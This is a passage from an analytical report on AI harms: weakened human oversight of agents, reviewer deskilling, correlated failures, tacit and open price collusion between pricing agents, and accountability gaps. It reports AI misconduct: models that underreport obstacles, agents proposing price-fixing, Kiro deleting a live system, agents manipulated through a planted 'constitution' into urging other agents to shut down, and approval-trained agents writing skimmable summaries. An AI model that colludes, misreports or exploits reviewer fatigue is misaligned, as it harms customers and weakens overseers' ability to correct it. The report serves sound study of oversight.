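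Noise is also a by-product that hardly anyone wants, whereas many people use a companion app for the attachment that might harm them. Taking away a chatbot can itself cause distress, unlike switching off a noisy machine. Half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected were at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. One was Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chat, which some users found very distressing. A stop condition for a companion app therefore needs a plan for the people who will lose their companion.

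### After the finance assistant closes

The user's missed rent is a continuity failure that engineers could have controlled. The hazard is that an essential payment falls due when neither the assistant nor the user can make it. The best control is to leave essential bills on automatic bank payments, from an account that the assistant doesn't need to top up. The company could also email her an updated timetable every month, showing each bill, its usual amount and the account it is paid from.

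A company that promised 60 days' notice might be unable to keep that promise if it ran out of money. To make the promise reliable, it would have to set aside enough money to keep essential payments running for those 60 days, and have someone else hold it.

The company can test these arrangements before anyone needs them. It might ask 200 volunteers to switch off the assistant for a month and manage from the emailed timetable, with staff ready to step in before a payment fails. If more than a set number needed that help, the company would stop taking on new bills until it had fixed the problem. Even if all 200 managed, the true failure rate could be about 1.5%, or 1,500 households among 100,000 subscribers. Volunteers are also likely to be more confident with money than the people most at risk.

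The £310 electricity bill is only partly an engineering problem. The timetable would show that she usually pays £130, and her bank could ask her to confirm any payment more than twice the usual amount. Those controls might catch this bill, but they wouldn't restore her ability to judge a tariff or a meter reading for herself.

Whether she should keep that ability is a question about how to live. Making her practise would override her decision, just as it would have for the user who handed over his bills because he hated doing them. If she knew what she was giving up and could take over when necessary, her choice is no more a safety failure than hiring an accountant. But if the company had told her she could leave at any time and kept the only copy of her timetable, she could fairly say it had wronged her, even if it had never closed.

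The same division applies to a widower who talks to an AI companion every evening and sees less of his friends. Engineers can make sure the companion doesn't plead with him to stay, and that he gets a warning before an update changes its personality. They can also measure whether he becomes more distressed over the year. But they have no test for whether talking to a chatbot is a worse way to spend an evening than watching television.

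## When weakened human oversight is a safety failure

Human oversight is people's ability to understand, question, correct and stop what an AI system does. Companies that use agents often rely on a person to catch the worst mistakes. This safety control weakens when that person stops checking or loses the skill to recognise a mistake. There is good evidence that people approve agents' actions with little scrutiny. There is less evidence that working with AI erodes their skills, and it is mixed.

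The company behind the household-finance assistant employs a reviewer to approve changes that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a policy or closing an account. The assistant proposes cancelling a customer's £34 monthly payment, which it describes as a duplicate subscription. The reviewer approves it in four seconds, her 160th approval of the day. The payment was for his buildings insurance. Five weeks later a pipe bursts, and he pays £9,000 for repairs that the policy would have covered. The harm to him is financial, but the hazard existed whenever the reviewer approved proposals without reading them.

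### What an overseer needs

To oversee an agent effectively, a person needs knowledge, attention, time, authority and a working means of intervening. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. A reviewer with the authority to reject any proposal and years of experience managing household accounts still lacks time if she receives 200 proposals in a seven-hour day. She has about two minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can properly check only 84 of them.

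Her knowledge also depends on the assistant's summary. If the summary leaves out the payee's name, even an attentive reader may miss the mistake. OpenAI found in November 2026 that, in two tests, its newer models more often failed to report obstacles they had met than its older models did.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build them into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

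| What the overseer needs | What Article 14 requires | How the finance company could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | People can understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly | The summary says "duplicate subscription" and omits the insurer's name |
| Attention | People can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | The reviewer approves the 160th proposal out of habit |
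| Time | Nothing specific | She has two minutes for a five-minute check |
| Authority | People can decide not to use the system, or can override or reverse its output | Her manager makes her justify every rejection |
| Means of intervening | People can interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The cancellation reaches the insurer before she can recall it |

The requirements are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If two reviewers each miss half of all errors and work independently, together they miss a quarter. But if both rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss the same errors.

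These obligations were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so companies still had no official standard for effective oversight.

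The finance assistant might never be subject to Article 14. The National Law Review lists stand-alone uses that include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying bills probably falls outside these uses, although a version of the assistant that assessed people's credit could be covered.

### Active and passive loss of control

In an *active loss of control*, an AI system resists correction, for example by continuing after someone tells it to stop. In a *passive loss of control*, people could still correct the system, but they have stopped checking it or no longer understand it well enough to know when it needs correction. The insurance cancellation was a passive loss. The reject button worked, and the assistant would have obeyed it.

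A company can guard against active loss with limits that the agent can't change, such as a bank's cap on payments. The reviewer needed fewer decisions and better information to recognise a £34 insurance premium, so a cap would not have helped her. Passive loss can also make active loss more dangerous, because people who have stopped checking take longer to notice that an agent is ignoring them.

Some cases are harder to classify. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, explains that agents look for another way to finish a task when someone denies a permission request. Users often want this, for instance when an agent can do the job without opening a private file. But it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose of the action. Suppose a customer refuses to let the assistant cancel her landline, and it moves her to a cheaper package instead. The assistant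 has stayed within its permissions, but she wanted it to leave the landline alone.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, and developers can't test every possible sequence of steps in advance, so people have to supervise the agents as they work. But an agent produces plans, explanations and records of its actions faster than anyone can review them. Users have to follow all this while doing their own work.

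Under this load, people take shortcuts. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

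The longer-term problem is lack of practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does on its own, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. The finance company hired its reviewer because she had handled hundreds of insurance policies herself, but after two years of reading summaries she might be slower to recognise a premium.

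Training on people's approvals, which taught the finance assistant to send its payment-limit request late at night, could make this worse. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so the agent may learn to write simpler, more confident summaries, which encourage overseers to check even less carefully.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on findings from different settings rather than a test of the whole process on people who oversee agents. Some of the evidence concerns people who used AI to write essays, a different task from checking an agent's actions. The feedback loop through training is a prediction. Critics also expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people can evaluate the results a search engine returns, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference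 makes oversight harder to learn, but people may still be able to learn it.

### Two colonoscopy studies

More direct evidence about loss of skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI software, they used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations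 before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or other changes over time could still explain it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how many adenomas they found. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

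A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss or gain.

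Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance. The loss might therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. It might also reflect how they look at the screen more than what they know. Zhou describes a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance while they used such software.

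An agent's overseer is more like the Polish doctors, because she works with the system regularly and has to notice its mistakes during the same period. A loss that would fade after several months without AI could still affect her every working day. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the doctors still did the examinations themselves.

Loss of unaided skill also doesn't mean patients are worse off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, although some later studies in ordinary practice found no such benefit. A hospital might accept some loss of skill if the software is always available and finds more adenomas. The loss would be more worrying if the software often broke down or missed growths that doctors used to find.

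### How often people approve without checking

The evidence is stronger that people stop checking when an agent repeatedly asks for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. This figure doesn't show that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. If 1% of an agent's proposals were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

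Anthropic tested more directly how carefully people check permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

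The testers had no projects of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaced most approval requests with an automated check. But even if the real catch rate were several times higher, many dangerous commands would still go unnoticed.

Besides tiredness, oversight can fail because users skip review or are told too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to their files. The finance company would have the same problem if the reviewer saw "amend payment instruction 4471" but not that this would cancel the customer's buildings insurance.

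In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners said they had stopped reading such details when they were tired, rushed or overloaded with information. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit, or a need to keep work moving, more than trust in the agent. A company would be mistaken to use such a record to justify giving the agent more freedom.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. This difference suggests that people pay more attention to a decision about the direction of the work than to the latest in a long series of commands. However, the two figures don't measure the same thing, since a user may reject a plan simply because she wants something different.

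Experience may also change how people oversee agents. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to watch closely and when to let the agent work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who carefully review an agent's code are equally careful about the actions it asks to take.

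### When a better agent leads to more harm

The number of harmful actions that get past a reviewer equals the number of actions the agent proposes, multiplied by the share that are harmful, multiplied by the share of harmful ones that the reviewer misses.

Suppose 1% of the assistant's 200 daily proposals are harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of those. The reviewer then sees two harmful proposals a day and misses an average of 0.2. An update later halves the assistant's error rate, so the reviewer sees only one harmful proposal a day. But after months of approving nearly everything, the reviewer catches only 50% of harmful proposals and misses an average of 0.5 a day.

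| | Harmful proposals a day | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions a day | Harmful actions in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant, alert reviewer | 2 | 90% | 0.2 | 50 |
| Better assistant, alert reviewer | 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 25 |
| Better assistant, weakened reviewer | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 125 |

The better assistant's customers suffer two and a half times as many harmful actions as before. The update reduces harm only if the reviewer still catches more than 80% of the harmful actions. If she caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 216 would get through in a year.

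These catch rates are illustrative, and no study has shown that halving an agent's errors would reduce a reviewer's performance by this much. The calculation also counts all harmful actions equally, although losing a magazine subscription matters far less than losing buildings insurance. Still, it shows that a company can't judge an update's safety from the agent's error rate alone.

### The reviewer as a safety control

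Weakened oversight is the clearest overlap between an ethical harm and a safety failure. The company's safety case depends on the reviewer catching 90% of harmful proposals, so her judgement is one of the system's safety controls, and anything that damages it weakens that control. An ethicist may object that the job dulls her abilities and leaves her to take the blame, and an engineer can reach the same practical conclusion from the 125 harmful actions.

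This argument is easier to make about cancelling the wrong insurance policy than about a man becoming attached to an AI companion, because people can more easily agree that the cancellation is bad than that the attachment harms him.

The company can also measure the reviewer's performance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. Suppose the company plants 20 harmful proposals a month and uses separate software to block any the reviewer approves. If she misses six or more, the company stops the assistant from cancelling policies but lets it keep making scheduled payments. A reviewer who catches 90% would fail this test by chance in about 1% of months, while one who catches 50% would fail it in about 98%.

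Such tests can turn into workplace surveillance. Managers might use the results to punish the reviewer, or she might learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones. If she fails, the company should first reduce her workload, since it gave her two minutes for a five-minute task. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotating staff between tasks and regular practice without AI. The reviewer could spend one day a fortnight handling accounts herself. They also suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's, which would reduce anchoring. The reviewer could look at the payment record and decide what it was for before reading the words "duplicate subscription".

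Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose doing more of the oversight before the agent acts. They argue that approving every step defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing broad patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. Under their proposal, a person sets rules and values for the agent, along with conditions under which it must stop and ask, then later inspects what it did and revises the rules. For the finance assistant, one rule could be that it never cancels insurance until it has named the insurer and confirmed that another policy covers the same property.

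If such rules settled 140 of the 200 daily proposals, the reviewer could check the remaining 60 in five hours, at five minutes each. But she would no longer see the other 140 in advance, so the company would need to inspect a sample afterwards to find cases the rules didn't anticipate.

### Oversight without fewer errors

Treating the person only as a safety control could also justify removing them. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers, more than a thousand people, caught only six of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the total from 937 to 943. If oversight existed only to prevent harmful actions, many companies could reasonably decide that such a small gain no longer justified having a person approve each action.

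But people may also value oversight because it lets them govern their own affairs. Suppose the assistant cancels a customer's £6 monthly subscription to a local newspaper that she rarely opens but keeps because she wants the paper to survive. The cancellation saves her money, she has other sources of news, and an automated check for harm finds nothing wrong. The assistant has still taken away a decision that was hers to make, even if her choice would have been worse by the company's measures.

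Baum and colleagues draw on a theory called *meaningful human control*, which sets two conditions. The system's behaviour must follow the relevant people's reasons, so that it would act differently if their reasons were different. Someone must also understand what the system can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for its actions. A self-driving car that always brakes and merges correctly can still fail the first condition if it hurries when its passenger wants a cautious journey. Similarly, the assistant could make each payment correctly while ignoring why the customer wanted to make it.

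They also argue that the person who sets an agent's rules must answer for what it does, even when she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. A lower error rate would not settle who owes the newspaper customer an explanation.

This objection does not justify keeping a person to press "approve" 200 times a day. A reviewer who doesn't read the proposals gives customers no more say over their lives than software would. The company could let an automated check handle routine changes and ask customers directly which payments they want to keep, including those that look wasteful. Before removing a human approval step, the company would need to find out how many errors the step catches and whether it gives someone a real choice.

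## Harms from AI systems acting together

Several AI systems can cause harm together even when each has passed its own tests. They can all make the same mistake at once, escalate in response to one another, keep prices high without agreeing to, or pass a task along until nobody is accountable for the result. Experiments have repeatedly produced high prices and shared errors, but there is little evidence of escalation.

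A woman asks her household-finance assistant to find boiler cover for no more than £15 a month. It negotiates with an agent that sells for a self-employed plumber, and they agree on £11 a month for five years, with a £180 exit fee and same-day repairs seven days a week. Neither agent had asked about her plan to move in a year or the Sundays he spends looking after his father.

The assistant's developer tests it on the price it gets, and the sales agent's developer tests it on the total value of its contracts, here £660. The assistant accepted a longer contract to get a lower price, and the sales agent offered Sunday repairs to get a longer contract. Both stayed within their permissions and told no lies. The harm is mainly financial. The customer could have bought cover for £14 a month that she could cancel at any time. It would have cost £36 more over the year but saved her the exit fee.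 The plumber must either pay someone to work Sundays for him or break the contract.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried a similar arrangement with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for them without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and most people were satisfied. However, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

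In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model to negotiate for them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and the stakes were low, but the result suggests that customer satisfaction is a poor test of whether an agent negotiates well.

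### When systems share a mistake

Researchers call heavy reliance on the same model or decision rule *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared rule can look best to each organisation using it and still leave society worse off, because the organisations' failures coincide.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to questions. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent working alone. The agents tended to be right or wrong together. In separate runs, the errors of agents using the same model had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. At that correlation, ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters (10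 / (1 + 9 × 0.68)).

How much of this agreement is excessive depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that changing this baseline can make estimates of excess agreement almost vanish. For example, two unrelated models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. This distinction doesn't help people harmed by the failure, but it matters to the company choosing a remedy. Buying a second model would help if the first one has a flaw, but much less if the task defeats both.

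Agents can also share a bad method of checking. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers were invited to try to break six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers. One researcher emailed two of the agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly dismissed this as a trick, but they checked by messaging the owner's account on the chat service Discord, and then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. If the warning had been true, the impostor would have controlled that account and both agents would have been fooled.

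One of the same two agents also helped the other. It refused a researcher's request to move a file, learned that the other agent had complied, and warned it that the request looked like probing. The second agent said it would refuse in future, although Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this in its memory files. The study was designed to find weaknesses rather than estimate failure rates, so it can't show how often agents help or mislead each other.

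### One failure a day, or a thousand at once

Suppose a company runs a thousand assistants, one per household, and each fails to make a payment on 0.1% of days. The company's staff can make 20 payments by hand in a day. If the failures are independent, about one assistant fails per day, and staff can make the missed payment themselves. If the failures all have a single cause, such as a change to a bank's login page, all thousand assistants fail together about once every 2.7 years, and staff can make only 20 of the thousand missed payments that day.

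| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a whole year with no failure | Practically zero | 69% |
| Payments that staff can't rescue, per 1,000 days | Practically none | 980 |

Suppose 1,000 households each use an AI assistant to pay their bills, each assistant fails on 0.1% of days, and staff can rescue 20 households a day. If the assistants fail independently, ten or more would fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years, so the staff could cope. If a shared cause makes them all fail on the same day, the staff would rescue 20 households and the other 980 would miss payments. Testing each assistant separately would give the same 0.1% failure rate in both cases.

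A year's trial could be even more misleading. The company would see about 365 failures if they were independent, and might delay the launch. If the failures had a shared cause, it would probably see none and conclude that the assistants were reliable.

Real systems fall between these extremes. If a tenth of each assistant's failures come from the shared cause, all thousand assistants still fail together about once in 27 years. The company could reduce the danger by updating 100 assistants at a time, so a faulty update would reach only 100 households before staff stopped it. This would not prevent failures caused by the bank's login page, so the company would also need a separate way to pay.

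### Loops between agents

Escalation happens when each system's response leads another to do more. The closest case in *Agents of Chaos* is a conversation that ran for about an hour. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The agents started from a question about coordination and designed a protocol for it, and one set up a program to check for new messages indefinitely. The agents eventually stopped the exchange themselves.

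The agents' conversation loop, which a researcher had requested, wasted the owners' computing power, but the agents' actions didn't become more dangerous. Three earlier attempts had produced no long conversation, although one left two programs running with no instruction to stop. The study therefore shows that agents can keep each other busy, but it offers little evidence that they push each other toward more extreme behavior.

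Escalation would be more harmful if each reply had consequences. Suppose the finance assistant disputes a £4 charge, and the supplier's agent treats repeated disputes as a sign of fraud. It asks for more documents, the assistant disputes the request, and after thirty rounds the supplier's agent closes the account, even though each agent has followed a sensible rule. Handing the dispute to a person after three rounds would stop the loop without anyone having to decide which agent was being unreasonable.

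### High prices without an agreement

Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, typically because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI pricing agents would do this. Two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They saw each other's past prices but couldn't communicate. Their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest avoiding competition.

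The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices settled above the competitive level with both. The competitive level is the price at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. In a 2026 repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

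To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the original runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices than it had the first time. When the sentence was about undercutting the rival, the agent set lower prices.

When the GPT-4 agent was the only seller in a market, it soon found a price close to the most profitable one, as intended, so a company testing its agent alone would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead a seller to collude, it replied that it would not. Merchants could therefore use such agents in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

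These were simple simulated markets, and small differences between sellers can bring prices down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers using DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They instructed a "patient" agent to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
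| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient agent and one seeking short-term profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using models of different sizes hardly helped, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. The effect of patience is also less certain than the table suggests. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was better than later profit, prices barely changed. Keppo and colleagues may have got a different result because they gave a more precise instruction, which specified how far ahead the agents should look.

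In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the software around a model also affects the prices its agents set. Agents that set a price every round from a full record of both sellers' prices kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally revised the range of prices they would charge, moved towards competitive prices. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could miss the software's effect.

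Agents that can write to each other sometimes propose price-fixing openly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which the company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed (Reece, 2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Anthropic's model recognised that price-fixing could be illegal and later moved towards it anyway. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports on other simulations, in which price-fixing cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs with Claude Fable 5.

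When agents openly propose collusion, a company can search their emails, but tacit collusion leaves only prices to examine. Keppo and colleagues note that businesses began using these agents too recently for researchers to have much evidence from real markets.

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable sequence

Stewart, in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, argues that ethical properties of single actions need not hold for the sequences that agents produce. The argument has four steps:

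1. Existing ethical frameworks mostly judge an AI system's actions one at a time.
2. Agents plan, remember and delegate, so their effect on people depends on a whole sequence of actions.
3. Whether a sequence is acceptable can depend on what the actions were and the order they came in, which a list of passes and fails doesn't record.
4. A sequence can therefore be unacceptable even though every action in it passed.

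Stewart concludes that auditors have to examine sequences of actions as well as individual ones, and gives the example of a three-stage hiring process. In a version with rounder numbers, two groups of 1,000 people apply for jobs, and a rule requires the second group's pass rate to be at least 80% of the first's. Each stage passes 50% of the first group and 40% of the second, so each stage just meets the rule. But 125 people from the first group get jobs and only 64 from the second, so the second group's overall rate is 51% of the first's. If agents from three different companies each handled one stage, every company could truthfully report that it had followed the rule.

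The arithmetic is correct, but it would be the same if three clerks did the screening. A simple remedy is to require at least 93% at each stage, which would guarantee about 80% overall (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80). In this example, checking each step separately works as long as someone derives the limit for each step from the limit for the whole.

Stewart says the argument would need revision if checks on single actions could provably limit the disparity across a sequence. Such checks can do this when the number of stages is fixed, but may not when an agent decides as it goes how many steps to take, what to remember and which other agents to use. The argument is strongest in the latter case, though Stewart supports it there with concepts and illustrations rather than experiments. One illustration, a healthcare algorithm that underserved Black patients because it used past spending to estimate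 medical need, is arguably a case of one badly chosen target.

Stewart also accepts that checking single actions can be enough for some systems, such as a spam filter that classifies each email with no memory of earlier ones.

The argument resembles the engineering point that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, as the immobilised cars did on the Washington ferries. But engineers usually have access to the design, while Stewart's outside auditor may not see an agent's plans or memory. Stewart is also concerned with unfairness as well as injury. A safety engineer could treat a hiring rate below 80% as a hazard and trace its causes through all three stages, but engineering wouldn't explain why the limit should be 80%, or what the company owes the people it turned away.

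### Who answers when no part failed

In another *Agents of Chaos* test, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for a chat channel and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" with special instructions, including one on which the agent was to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. The agent also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

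If that second agent had acted on the rules, an investigator would have found that it was following a document from another agent, and that agent was following a document in its own memory. The researcher who planted the instructions would still be responsible, but nobody is responsible in that way for the boiler contract.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that agents can now do serious damage faster than institutions can assign responsibility for it or provide a remedy. They draw on the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems accountable. Blame may then fall on whoever was closest to it. They cite a 13-hour outage in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a fault but deleted and rebuilt a live system. Amazon attributed the outage to user error because an engineer's permissions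 had been too broad.

People had decided what the agent could delete, and nobody had extended Amazon's two-person approval rule to cover it, which left a gap in safety control. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no means of interrupting the agent, but the people who made those decisions could still be held responsible for them.

Harm from tacit collusion between pricing agents can be controllable even if every merchant acted in good faith and nobody deserves blame. A regulator could measure prices and order changes to the agents.

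The boiler contract involves a gap in control because nobody had the job of comparing the finished contract with what both customers needed. There may also be a gap in responsibility, but the companies could fix the gap in control without settling who was at fault. The agents could ask about moving plans and working days before agreeing to a contract longer than a year, and both customers could have three days to reject the terms. The companies would also need a joint record of the negotiation, since each can explain only its own agent's concessions.

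Whether anyone is to blame depends largely on what the developers could have foreseen. Each chose a target that left out much of what its customers cared about, and let its agent sign without asking. If they knew this could produce bad contracts, both failed in a duty and share responsibility. If nobody could reasonably have expected it, there may be no one to blame for the first such contract. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an agent's rules must answer for what it does, even when they are not at fault. On that view, the companies could still owe both customers an explanation and a remedy.

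In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a simpler case, involving one company and one false statement. It rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and awarded C$812 to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. In the boiler case, both companies could show that their agents had said nothing false, and each could blame the other's concession. One solution would be to let each customer claim from the company whose agent had acted for them, and leave the companies to divide the cost. The boiler customer could then recover the £180 without proving which agent had caused the loss.

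## How companies and governments classify these harms

How a harm is handled depends on which policy covers it. If a company lists the harm in its safety framework, it may have to test for it and hold back a model that crosses a limit. If the harm appears only in a code of conduct for the model, the company may train and monitor against it without setting a point at which to stop. Developers and governments usually treat loss of control in the first way and dependence in the second, and they have moved manipulation back and forth between the two.

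### Persuasion at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting on their own, and persuasion. Strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes human effort, but the company expected models to produce it with almost none. It graded each model on four levels after adding safeguards.

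| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | As persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person | Release it |
| High | As persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Neither |

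OpenAI rated two of its 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1, as medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which it could release a model. Newer models would probably exceed medium, since they have shifted opinions more than world-champion debaters did. It is unclear whether they would rate as high, because outperforming a debater in conversation falls far short of changing opinion across a country.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the new criteria for tracking, but didn't name the criterion it failed. The company argued that many persuasion risks needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion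 through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI kept studying persuasion after this change, including its effects on emotional wellbeing. But a high score on a persuasion test no longer blocked a release under the framework.

### What the 2026 listing requires

In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and defines it as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how it meets new laws in California and the EU, and called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious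 risks.

Listing manipulation as a category requires very little of OpenAI. For the other three categories, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and sets three tiers of capability, but it sets no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but without a tier for manipulation, no test result would show that a model had reached that point.

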